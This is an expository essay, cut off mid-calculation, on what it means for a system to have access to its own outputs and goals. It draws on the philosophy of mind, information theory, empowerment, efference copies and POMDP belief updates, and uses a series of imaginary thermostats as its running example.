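# Access-based definitions of agency: what it means for a system to have access to its own outputs and goals

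## What "access" means when we speak of agents

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that acts, such as a person, a dog, a robot or a program that trades shares. Philosophers have mostly tied the word to intentional action. On the standard theory described in the *Agency* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movements in the right way. Computer scientists use the word more loosely and readily apply it to a thermostat. An access-based definition of agency adds the requirement that certain facts about the system be available to the system itself, chiefly what it is outputting and which outcome its behaviour is directed at.

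"Access-based" is a label for a family of conditions, not a single established theory. The conditions come from the philosophy of action, work on consciousness, causal modelling, information theory, control engineering and decision theory, and grouping them is a reconstruction. One of them is Harry Frankfurt's 1971 proposal about what distinguishes persons from other agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, persons have desires about their own desires, so a person can notice a motive and want to be rid of it. This amounts to quite a demanding condition on access to one's own goals.

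### The agent model

Discussions of agents usually start with two parts, an agent and its environment. Poole and Mackworth (2023) call the two together a world in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook. The system is the part of the world that someone draws a boundary around. Anything that crosses the boundary inwards is an input (a temperature reading, a keystroke, a shove), and anything that crosses it outwards is an output. When the system counts as an agent, people call its outputs actions.

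In this account, an agent's action at any moment depends on its prior knowledge, current stimuli, past experience, goals or preferences, and abilities, meaning the primitive actions it can carry out. The agent has an internal belief state that changes as stimuli arrive. This belief state and the stimuli together determine the agent's next action.

A policy is the rule that maps inputs to outputs. If x_t is the input at time t and a_t is the output, the history up to time t is h_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, …, x_t), and the policy is a function π such that a_t = π(h_t). The goal is usually represented as a ranking of outcomes, and a policy is good to the extent that its outputs tend to bring about highly ranked outcomes.

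This notation includes the agent's own past outputs in the history without specifying how the agent gets access to them. To have that access, a physical device must either record its outputs or recompute them from its past inputs, and many real devices do neither. Recomputing them is possible if the policy is deterministic, but it still takes memory and computation.

An agent's "output" can mean the command it sends or the effect of that command. An earlier edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* treats the command sent to the actuators, the motors and switches that act on the world, as what the agent controls. Because actuators can be slow or broken, the effect may come late or not at all. A thermostat's output could be the electrical signal for "on" or the heat coming off the radiator, depending on where one draws the boundary, and a perfect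 record of the device's signals may not show that the radiator is cold.

Poole and Mackworth end their description by saying, "An agent does not have access to anything else." Anything that leaves the listed inputs unchanged cannot change what the agent does. This sense of access requires only that a fact be able to affect the agent's action.

### Four ways to have a goal

Goals are on that list, so by this standard an agent has access to them. But Poole and Mackworth write that an agent "does not have to know its preferences explicitly" (the earlier edition omits "explicitly"). Their example is a thermostat that turns a heater on and off. They say a preference for a pleasant temperature is embedded in the device, though the device arguably does not know that it has this preference. Both statements can be true only if access to a goal requires less than knowledge of it. How much less is hard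 to say, partly because "the system has a goal" can mean at least four different things.

Saying that a system has access to its goals can mean that an observer finds it useful to describe the system that way. Poole and Mackworth treat purpose as a modelling assumption, which may or may not suit the task. Someone working with a drug-sniffing dog will want to model the dog as having aims. A model without aims may be enough for someone who sees the dog as just part of the surroundings.

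Having a goal can also mean that something selected the system's behaviour for an end. A designer does this for artefacts, so the course slides of Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list room temperature as the thermostat's "delegated goal". Natural selection does it for animals. Daniel Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, gives the example of the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest. This behaviour has a clear evolutionary rationale, but the chick is unaware of it.

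A system stores a goal when one of its parts, the goal variable, holds a value that determines which outcome its behaviour is directed at. Changing that value redirects the behaviour. The cuckoo chick may have no goal variable. Its wiring produces the shove, and this doesn't require a separate part that could be reset to make the chick aim at something else.

Finally, the goal can be available to the system, so that the system can use it. Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith observed that a trained neural network can contain knowledge "in the system" that is not yet knowledge "to the system". Training stores everything the network has learned about a subject in the same connections, which makes it nearly impossible to operate on one piece of that knowledge without the rest. In *Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith proposed that a child's mind gradually turns the first kind of knowledge into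 the second, a process she called representational redescription. Dennett, commenting on her paper with Clark, gave the example of a polar bear, which copes with snow far better than a lion would but cannot stop to consider snow in general. He suspected that only creatures with language can do that, though the contrast does not depend on his being right about language.

The same device can have different goals under these meanings. Suppose a designer wants a room kept at 20 degrees and the thermostat has 20 stored in its memory, but a faulty wire feeds its comparison circuit a constant 17. Anyone watching the room would say that the thermostat aims at 17 degrees.

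### Four thermostats

A set of four imaginary thermostats makes the differences easier to keep track of.

- T1 is a metal strip, fixed at the factory, that switches a heater at 20 degrees. As the room cools the strip bends and closes a contact. No part of T1 holds the number 20.
- T2 measures the temperature and compares it with a number in a register, which is a small memory cell. With 20 in the register the room settles near 20 degrees, and with 18 it settles near 18.
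- T3 works like T2, but it also records its own switching commands and uses them to predict the temperature.
- T4 does everything that T3 does. It can also inspect the register and change it.

In an ordinary room, an observer would struggle to tell T1 from T2, because both heat when it is colder than 20 degrees and stop when it is warmer. T3 behaves differently. Suppose the reading is 19.5 degrees. If T3's record shows that the heater has been on for the last twenty minutes, the radiator is still hot and will warm the room past 20 by itself, so T3 switches off early. If the record shows that the heater has been off for an hour, T3 switches on. T2 issues the same command in both cases, because it has only the reading to compare with its target. When the fuel runs low, T4 might read the 20 in its register and replace it with 17.

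All four have the goal of a 20-degree room in the sense that an observer can describe them that way, and in the sense that a designer built them for it. T2, T3 and T4 also store the goal. It is less clear whether the goal is available to T2. The stored number affects T2's commands, so the goal is available on the thin notion of access. But the number affects them only through the comparison with the current reading, and no other part of T2 can use it.

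### Availability for use

Philosophers of mind have a richer notion of access to offer here. Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, introduced the term "access consciousness" for states whose content is available in a particular way. A state is access-conscious if, because one is in it, a representation of its content is

1. poised for use as a premise in reasoning,
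2. poised for the rational control of action, and
3. poised for the rational control of speech.

The three conditions together are sufficient. Block did not think the last was necessary, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have such states. He still thought what a creature can report is often the best practical guide to whether it has them.

Block's main illustration is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people with a blind area in their field of vision. When such a patient is shown a vertical line there and asked what he saw, he answers "nothing". But when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some of these patients guess reliably. Information about the line is in the brain and can affect what the patient says, but he cannot reason from it or act on it of his own accord. Block then imagines a "superblindsight" patient who has learned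 to prompt himself, so that the fact about the line comes to mind, still with no visual experience of it. This patient does have access. His eyes may deliver no more information than before, but he can use it in more ways.

Block defined access so that ordinary blindsight guesses fall outside it, and he acknowledged that this was a choice: "Access comes in various degrees and kinds". This matters for T2, whose register looks rather like the blindsight patient's line, since the information it holds drives one response and nothing else. In an interview with Neil Manson, Block described access consciousness as being poised for "global control", whereas T2's target has only very local control. T4's target can enter into more than one process, which brings it somewhat closer to Block's definition but does not fully meet it. Block was writing about minds that reason, and the thermostats on the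 list do little reasoning. The form of his definition still carries over, in that having access to something depends on what one can do with it.

Daniel Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes the word "poised" to name a particular kind of disposition, a readiness that may or may not be exercised. So a system can have access to a fact that it is not using. T4 has access to its target throughout a mild week in which it never reads the register. Measures of access from information theory and causal modelling have to account for this, since a record of what a system did may be poor evidence of what it could have done.

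Access in this sense does not depend on whether the system has experiences. Block wanted to separate access from what he called phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. People often conflate the two, and he thought this had produced bad arguments. Whether content is accessible depends on what a representation of it does in a system, and we can investigate that in a thermostat or a person without settling whether either has experiences.

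### The view that agency needs no inner access

The best-known opposing position is the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) presented in *True Believers* as one of three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, as when one predicts when an alarm clock will ring from the time set on its dial. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that any system for which this last strategy yields many reliable predictions really does have beliefs and desires, because that is all there is to having them. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective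 fact. To count, the strategy must also add predictive power. Describing a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the world adds none, because we already knew that it would stay put. The strategy does not require us to identify inner representations first, since we interpret a system's inner states as representations only after finding that the strategy works on it. T1, which has no stored target, therefore qualifies about as well as T2 does.

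Internal structure matters again in Dennett's account as systems get more complicated. A simple thermostat's mechanism, he points out, could be connected to different equipment and regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the thermostat also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, such swaps would become harder, until almost no other setting would suit it. For Dennett this is a difference of degree, and there is no single moment at which real representation begins. His argument also suggests a limit on T4, which can read the number in its register but contains hardly anything that makes that number a temperature. If the same circuit were connected to a float and a pump, it would inspect and revise a water level.

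Some philosophers deny that successful prediction is enough to show that a system has beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who hold that it is right to ascribe them only to something with the right internal states. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks for a certain unity in the behaviour. An animal gets food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs. He doubts that any physiological account would show what those episodes have in common, whereas "it wants food" does. T1 does poorly on this test because one mechanism, the bending strip, explains everything it does.

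Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical worry in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay by a writer who goes by jbkjr. Shah asked why the intentional stance, even if it has predicted a system well so far, should keep doing so in circumstances nobody has observed. Shah had AI systems in mind, where the feared behaviour is precisely the kind that has not happened yet. jbkjr replied that one can demand predictions that hold up in new situations, but conceded that getting them takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. In jbkjr's view, those assumptions explain why the stance succeeds, while the stance still defines "agent". Shah agreed with this reply.

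That seems right as far as it goes, and even a follower of Dennett still has a reason to care about what is stored where. T1 and T2 may behave alike for years, but only T2 has a register that can be corrupted. A power surge that flips a single bit in that register can turn 20 into 84, after which T2 never switches the heater off.

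## Formal definitions of access: information, causation and use

One way to measure access is to ask how much a memory's contents reveal about the thing they record. Claude Shannon's information theory answers that question in bits. Let X be the fact in question and M the state of the memory. The entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) is the uncertainty about X before anyone looks at the memory, and H(X|M) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after looking. The mutual information is the reduction:

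I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Suppose X is the toss of a fair coin, so that H(X) is 1 bit, and M is a memory cell that copies X correctly nine times out of ten. Someone who finds a 1 in the cell can be 90 per cent sure that X is 1. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|M) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

which leaves about 0.53 bits of mutual information. An error rate of 10 per cent costs nearly half the information, because nobody looking at the cell can tell which copies are the bad ones.

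### Why shared information is not enough

Mutual information is symmetric, so M has exactly as much information about X as X has about M, whereas reading goes one way. Suppose two of these cells are in different houses and both copy the same weather report, each making independent errors 10 per cent of the time. They agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so they share about 0.32 bits, even though neither cell reads the other and only the weather report connects them.

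Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, asked what it means physically for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. In one of his examples, a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores its location. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces there, so the case shares information with the object's position too. Flint concluded that knowledge requires information, but that the information must also be useful and accessible. Many other things can leave traces on the case, and anyone who doesn't know about them will learn very little about the object's position from the case. This reduces the amount of shared information, but it gives no reason to think that the computer can read its own case.

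Mutual information can also understate access. If a thermostat's target is always 20 degrees, the target's entropy H(X) is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything else. But the thermostat still uses the target each time it compares the room temperature with it.

### Reading as a causal relation

Both problems go away if we ask what would happen if someone changed X. Write do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside, as opposed to finding it there. Then M reads X if there are two values x and x′ for which

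P(M | do(X = x)) ≠ P(M | do(X = x′)).

The noisy memory cell passes because M equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X is set to 1, and with probability 0.1 when X is set to 0. The cells in the two houses fail because resetting one by hand does not affect the other, which still depends on the weather. The constant target passes because changing it to 18 changes what the comparison circuit receives.

M has to cover the system's whole internal state here, or the test can miss a connection. For example, a device might draw a random bit K and then encode X as a bit C that is 0 if X and K match and 1 if they differ. C is 0 half the time whatever X is, so setting X does not change the distribution of C. But it does change the joint distribution of K and C, which always match when X = 0 and never match when X = 1.

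This causal condition is still very easy to meet. Suppose a system writes every temperature reading to a log that no part of the system uses. Changing the temperature changes the log, so the system counts as reading the temperature, even though the log affects nothing else it does. Flint gives an example in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, a later post in the series. A go-kart drives straight ahead until it bumps into a wall, then makes a small correction and carries on, all while recording data from various sensors on a hard drive. It shares more information with the track than a kart that uses a camera to plan its turns, though none of the recorded data affects how it drives.

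Flint proposed a test to tell these karts apart. The world is frozen just as the kart enters a right turn, and the turn is replaced with a left one. The kart's performance is then compared with how it would have done had it approached a left turn from the start. The planning kart does worse after the swap because it has partly committed itself to turning right, while the recording kart drives the same way in both cases. Flint takes the size of the drop in performance as a measure of how much knowledge the kart has accumulated. The test only detects information that takes time to gather, so it misses the recording kart's collisions with the wall, which give it some access to where the wall is but affect its steering at once.

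Flint found the proposal inadequate because of a counterexample in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone can use it. He thought it would be strange to deny that the map is knowledge. One commenter replied that the go-kart and ship examples mix up how much knowledge a place contains with how easily a particular agent can extract it. That seems right, since the hard drive contains plenty of knowledge but the kart has no way to extract it. Another comment proposed that knowledge of X in some region is accessible to an agent to the extent that the agent can make its behaviour depend on X by observing that region and not X itself. The same comment noted that accessibility comes in degrees. A navigator with 10,000 hours of video taken by passing ships could eventually work out the shape of the coast, but would do far better with a map.

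### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the measure. They start with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule f takes an observation m, or no observation, and returns a probability for every possible value of X. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the score of the best rule in the set:

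H_V(X|M) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[m](x) that any f in V achieves

H_V(X) is the same quantity for a reader who gets no observation. The usable information is then

I_V(M → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|M).

V must always allow the reader to ignore the observation, so the result is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information.

In the scrambled-bit example, the pair (K, C) has 1 bit of mutual information with X. Either cell alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, so a reader that can consult only one cell still has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing X, and its usable information is zero. A reader that can compare the two cells has 1 bit of usable information.

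Xu and colleagues consider a larger, real-world example in which text is encrypted with RSA (a standard scheme whose encryption key is public). Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so by Shannon's measure the encrypted copy carries as much information about the text's topic, or anything else, as the original does. For an ordinary language-processing program, the usable information in the encrypted copy is about zero, and decrypting the copy raises it. Processing data never increases mutual information in Shannon's theory (a result called the data processing inequality), but usable information is deliberately defined so that processing can increase it. For example, if a circuit compares K with C and writes the answer in a third cell, the usable information for the one-cell reader rises from zero bits to one.

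This also addresses another of Flint's objections, that mutual information does not distinguish raw sensor data from a useful model built from that data. The model contains no more information than the data, but a reader with limited time can do more with it. Similarly, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a learned representation that encodes a quantity in a highly nonlinear way can contain a lot of information about it, very little of which is usable.

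*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of this measure for single cases, which can be negative. When the noisy cell is right, it raises the reader's probability for the true value from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, the probability falls to 0.1, a loss of about 2.32 bits. The cell is right nine times out of ten, so the average is the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. A system can therefore have access to a fact in general and still be misled by that access in a particular case.

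Xu and colleagues leave the choice of V to the analyst, and the amount of usable information depends on that choice. The kart's hard drive is full of usable information for a laptop. To measure the kart's own access, V should contain only rules that the kart's parts can carry out on memory they can reach. No part of the kart reaches the hard drive, so no rule in V can use it and the usable information is zero. Even with this restriction, the measure captures prediction rather than causation. The cells in the two houses still have 0.32 bits of usable information about each other. The measure therefore has to be added to the causal condition and cannot replace it.

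### What a system loses without the information

Another way to define use is by what happens when the information is removed. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the part of a system's correlation with its environment that the system needs to keep existing.

1. Decide what counts as the system, how long to watch it, and how likely the various starting states of the system and its environment are.
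2. Choose a viability function, which scores how well the system has kept itself going by the end of that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use minus the entropy of the system's state, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would be alive.
3. Scramble the correlation, replacing the joint distribution p(x, y) of system and environment with the product p(x)p(y), and let events run. The drop in viability is the value of the information.
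4. Find the most thorough partial scrambling that costs no viability. The mutual information left after it is the amount of semantic information.

Moving rocks between fields does not make them crumble any faster over the following year, so a rock's correlations with its field have almost no value. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if someone moves them to random places, because they can't find their stores.

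Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent looking for food that lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it doesn't need to tell the three middle places apart. Treating those places as one leaves three cases, with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which amount to about 1.37 bits. The rest of the information is accurate but makes no difference to the agent. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the theory to a foraging agent and found a similar threshold. The forager could lose correlations down to a certain level without any effect on its survival, but each further bit lost below that level did affect it.

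The unread log and the encrypted copy without a key both score zero on this measure because scrambling either one changes nothing. The measure also counts misused information. If a mutant bacterium detects food and swims away from it, the information has negative value, but the amount of semantic information is still positive because the information affects the bacterium's survival.

As a definition of access, though, semantic information is tied too closely to survival. If someone scrambled a thermostat's temperature readings, it would heat the room badly, but the device would probably last about as long as before. If the system is defined as the device alone, then, its semantic information is close to zero. If the system is the whole house, the same readings may carry a lot of semantic information, because they help keep the pipes from bursting in a freeze. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept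 that their measures depend on where the boundary is drawn, and suggest that one could find agents by looking for the boundaries that make the measures largest.

The thermostat could instead be scored on how well it keeps the room at 20 degrees. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to using a goal assigned by a scientist, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They concede that the scientist also picks the viability function, but point out that it applies to any physical system, and that a system almost always has to stay in existence to achieve anything else. Their objection is fair as a point about meaning, but it is weaker against a definition of access, because a thermostat can use its readings, or fail to, regardless of whose purpose that serves.

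The measure is a poor substitute for the causal condition for two other reasons. First, it counts correlations whatever their source, so a bird that shelters when the air pressure falls has semantic information about the coming storm, although the storm did not cause what the bird senses. Second, it can miss access when information is redundant. Suppose an animal knows of two equally good sources of food and has time to reach only one. Scrambling what it knows about either source does it no harm, because it can go to the other, so an experimenter who scrambled the information about one source at a time would wrongly conclude that the animal used neither piece of information.

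Scrambling also reveals only the uses that occur during the chosen period, so a test run in a mild week would not show that T4 can inspect its own target. The starting conditions must include weeks when the fuel runs low.

### Write access

A system has write access to a variable when its internal state can change that variable's value. The usual measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. For an action A and a later state S′, it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

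E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains empowerment in plain terms. It is zero bits if the agent's actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states. A switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits of control over a lamp. The calculation is the same as for the noisy memory cell.

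The definition takes a maximum because a system may have control that it isn't exercising. A thermostat that has left the heating off all summer has sent the same command every day, so its commands have no mutual information with anything, but it could still turn the heating on. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring the agent's situation, separate from any model of what the agent will actually do. Because the calculation supplies the actions itself, a common cause of actions and outcomes cannot create the appearance of control.

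Authors differ over what S′ should be. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, defines it as what the agent's own sensors later register, which excludes any influence the agent cannot perceive. Someone who posts a letter and never hears back has still changed the world, so write access needs a wider S′. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a chosen "sensor" determines which parts of the future state count, and it may include all of them.

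A system can have control that it is unable to use. For example, a lamp in another room might have a single button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. If you know whether the lamp is on, you can choose whether it ends up lit, so you have 1 bit of empowerment. If you don't know and both states are equally likely, the lamp ends up lit half the time whatever you do, so you have none. A calculation that takes the lamp's current state as given yields 1 bit even in the second case, where you can't use that control.

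Csaky (2026) generalizes this in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*. He says that an agent has full authority conditional on the state if, for every starting state and every target, some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. The lamp's button provides this. Strong overwrite authority requires that, for each target, a single sequence works from every starting state. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons provides it. If two states fit everything the agent has observed, and no single sequence takes both to the target, the agent will fail in at least one of them, because it cannot tell them apart and must do the same thing in both. To be guaranteed control, the agent must therefore either identify the part of the state that determines which action is right or have strong overwrite authority.

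The proof is short and there is little in it to dispute. It allows the agent to identify the state while acting, as someone does who presses the button, goes to look and presses again if necessary. It doesn't imply that write access always depends on read access. In the same draft, Csaky constructs an agent that has any number of bits of empowerment but no information about the hidden state, because the variable it sets is unrelated to that state. He also constructs an agent that identifies the hidden state perfectly but can't change anything.

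In 2025, David Abel and colleagues introduced "plasticity", the counterpart of empowerment for the opposite direction. It measures how much an agent's observations can influence its later actions, so an unread log contributes nothing to it. Csaky shows that the two directions can compete. If an agent's actions and observations are connected only through a channel that carries at most b bits in total, the influence in both directions cannot add up to more than b bits, so an agent that uses the whole channel for control will learn nothing through it.

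### How the definitions divide the cases

These pieces combine into a definition of usable access, though none of the papers combines them this way. A system has usable access to X if setting X changes the system's internal state, if rules that its own parts can carry out on that state predict X better than they could without the state, and if those predictions can affect what the system does. As with empowerment, X should range over values that someone sets from outside, because otherwise a target that never changes would again count as inaccessible.

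The prediction requirement is needed to exclude cases such as a device that flashes a light in time with its own encrypted record. If the recorded fact changes, the flashes change too, so the fact causally affects the device's behaviour, but the device cannot do anything with the fact that it could not do with random noise.

The table applies each definition to the cases above. Usable information here means information that a reader made up of the system's own parts could use. The last column shows the combined definition.

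| Case | Mutual information | Causal reading | Usable information | Semantic information | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cell with 10 per cent errors, which guides behaviour | Yes, 0.53 bits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if survival depends on it | Yes |
| Cells in two houses that copy the same weather report | Yes, 0.32 bits | No | Yes | Only if survival depends on the match | No |
| Log that no part of the system can consult | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
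| Log that the system could consult but has not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not over that period | Yes |
| Encrypted copy without the key | Yes | Yes | No, about 0 bits | No | No |
| Stored target that never changes | No, 0 bits | Yes | No, 0 bits | No | Yes |

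## Access to one's own outputs

A system can produce a command without having access to it. Sending the command may leave no trace in the system, and any trace it does leave may not show where the command came from. A system can be related to an output in at least four ways.

- It can cause the output. T2, the thermostat that only compares a reading with a stored target, sends "on" or "off" and keeps nothing of the command afterwards.
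- It can sense the output's effects. T2's reading rises once the heater has warmed the room, though it would rise in the same way if the sun came out.
- It can keep a copy of the command, as T3 does.
- It can treat the output as self-caused, which means handling it differently from an identical event that something else brought about.

Under the definition of usable access, T2 arguably has a little access to its past commands through the thermometer, because a warm room on a winter's day makes it more likely that the heater has been on. T3's copy provides the same information sooner and without the ambiguity.

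Whether T3 also needs to treat its commands as self-caused depends on who else can use the heater. Suppose the landlord can switch it on from his phone, and his commands go into the same log as T3's. An entry for "heater on at six" shows how hot the radiator is, whoever sent the command. But the landlord may have switched the heater on because he had heard frost was forecast, so his commands give information about the weather that T3's own do not. T3 could use the log to anticipate frost only if it could tell which entries were its own.

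These relations concern commands that the system has already sent or is sending. Predicting a command it has not yet chosen raises separate difficulties.

### The copy of the command

Animals face the sun-or-heater problem whenever they move. When you turn your eyes, the image of the room sweeps across your retinas much as it would if the room had moved, yet the room seems to stand still. Hermann von Helmholtz suggested in the nineteenth century that the brain corrects for this using the commands it sends to the eye muscles. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* recounts his demonstration. If you press on your eyelid, your eye moves without any command to the muscles, and the world seems to move.

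The German biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, turned this into a general principle. They distinguished reafference, sensory input caused by an animal's own movements, from exafference, input caused by changes in the outside world. On their account, the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, the efference copy, and subtracts the command's expected effect from the sensory input. Roger Sperry proposed a similar idea the same year, which he called "corollary discharge".

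If s is the image movement that the eye registers and ŝ is the movement that the copy predicts, the remainder is

r = s − ŝ

Suppose a fly turns left by 30 degrees, which should shift the image 30 degrees to the right. If the eye registers 30 degrees, r is zero and the surroundings have stayed still. If it registers 40 degrees, r is 10 and the surroundings have moved by 10 degrees.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt studied a reflex that makes a fly turn to follow its surroundings when they rotate around it. The reflex does not pull the fly back when it turns on its own. But if an experimenter twists the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swaps left and right for its eyes, the fly circles continuously. The copy of the motor command predicts a shift of +30, but the eye registers −30. Subtracting the prediction leaves −60, so the reflex adds to the turn that triggered it.

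But a year later, Mittelstaedt pointed out that the fly's behaviour does not require a copy. An ordinary feedback loop also runs away when someone reverses its sign. The animal can still turn voluntarily if it resets the loop's target to a moving image during the turn. T2 likewise follows a change to its target without any record of its commands. *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory* (2022) goes further, arguing that von Holst came close to inventing control theory independently, but arrived at the efference copy because he knew too little about negative feedback.

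An animal that copes well with the effects of its own movements may therefore be doing so the way T2 does. Better evidence for a copy of the command comes from cases in which the command and the movement don't match, such as when you press on your eye.

### Why people cannot tickle themselves

The comparator model applies the efference copy to human movement. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* uses the example of lifting a hand from one's lap. The model has four steps.

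1. The motor system estimates where the hand is, compares this with where the hand should be, and issues a command to close the gap.
2. The command goes to the muscles. A copy goes to a forward model, a mechanism that predicts where the hand will end up and what the person will feel.
3. Before the hand moves, the system compares the predicted position with the desired one and can adjust the command.
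4. After the hand has moved, the system compares the predicted sensation with the actual one.

If the sensations match, the brain dampens them. According to *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self*, the match also produces the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling the movement.

Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, tested the damping with two robots. People moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and the other robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than a touch the robot produced by itself. The touch became more tickly as the experimenters increased the delay between the left hand's movement and the touch, or the difference in direction between them.

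The delays changed how well the touch matched a prediction based on the motor command. The left hand made the same movement each time and the right palm received the same touch, so neither can explain the difference in the ratings. People can also learn a new prediction. After many touches with a constant delay, delayed touches feel less ticklish than before and immediate ones feel more ticklish.

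A similar experiment used a foam-tipped rod instead of the robots and scanned the brains of six volunteers. An area that processes touch was less active when the volunteers moved the rod themselves than when an experimenter moved it. Results from later scanning studies conflict on which brain areas are involved.

A touch from someone else can also be predictable, yet it still tickles, as Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) note in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*. Perhaps feeling one's own hand move is what matters. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes a machine that Weiskrantz and colleagues built to separate the effect of feeling the hand move from the effect of commanding the movement. The machine tickled people through their own active movement, a movement of their hand that they did not command, or another person's movement. Active movement tickled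 least, uncommanded movement tickled more, and another person's movement tickled most. Feeling the hand move therefore accounts for some of the damping, and issuing the command adds more. A later experiment by Kilteni and colleagues found damping only with active movement, which points to an even larger role for the command.

The idea of a precise comparison has weaker support. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that people are less ticklish to someone else's touch while making a tickling movement on themselves. A prediction of one's own touch shouldn't cancel another person's, so the paper proposes a more general inhibition. Even this inhibition needs a signal that the person is moving, and the comparison of active and passive movement suggests that part of this signal comes from the command. The disagreement is mostly about how much detail the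 copy carries and what the brain does with it.

Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) write in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* that none of the people in the two-robot experiment noticed the delays. Their ratings depended on a mismatch they could not report. The review also describes people who drew a straight line on a screen while false feedback forced their hidden hand to veer off course. They compensated without knowing that it was veering. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that people are usually aware of what they are trying to do and of the predicted result, but not of the motor commands. In Block's terms, the command copy has local influence but is not poised for report, so a person can have usable access to an output without being able to describe it.

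Neurological cases further distinguish the four relations. After an amputation, some people can still feel themselves move the missing limb. Blakemore and colleagues propose that the brain still issues commands and the forward model still predicts movement from them, so the person feels a movement that does not take place. In this case there is a copy of a command without the usual output. Over time the predictions adapt, and many patients lose this ability.

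In delusions of control, which occur in schizophrenia, patients still produce the output they intend and know what it is. A patient intends to pick up a pen and knows that he has picked it up, but it seems to him that an outside force moved his fingers. Some patients with frontal lobe damage make the opposite mistake. The sight of an object triggers an action that does not suit the situation, and they believe they intended it.

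### Using the last command to interpret the present

The mathematics of decision-making shows what a copy of a command is worth to a system that cannot see everything. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the world is in some state s that the agent cannot observe directly. The agent instead holds a belief b, which gives each possible state a probability. After it takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief is

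b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o in state s′ after action a. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) gives the rule in this form. Some versions drop a from the observation term, but a remains in T, so the agent's own last action is an input to the calculation.

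The agent doesn't need to keep a complete record of its actions and observations. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) explains that the agent can calculate its new belief from its previous belief, its latest action and its latest observation. That belief contains everything in the past that is useful for choosing an action. A controller could therefore erase its copy of each command as soon as it had updated its belief.

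Suppose a controller heats a room whose window is open with probability 0.5. With the heater on, the room warms with probability 0.9 if the window is closed and 0.3 if it is open. With the heater off, the room warms with probability 0.1 either way. The window does not change state, so only the observation term matters.

The controller switches the heater on, and the room does not warm. This had a probability of 0.7 if the window was open and 0.1 if it was closed. A controller with a copy of its command calculates

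P(open | on, not warm) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.875

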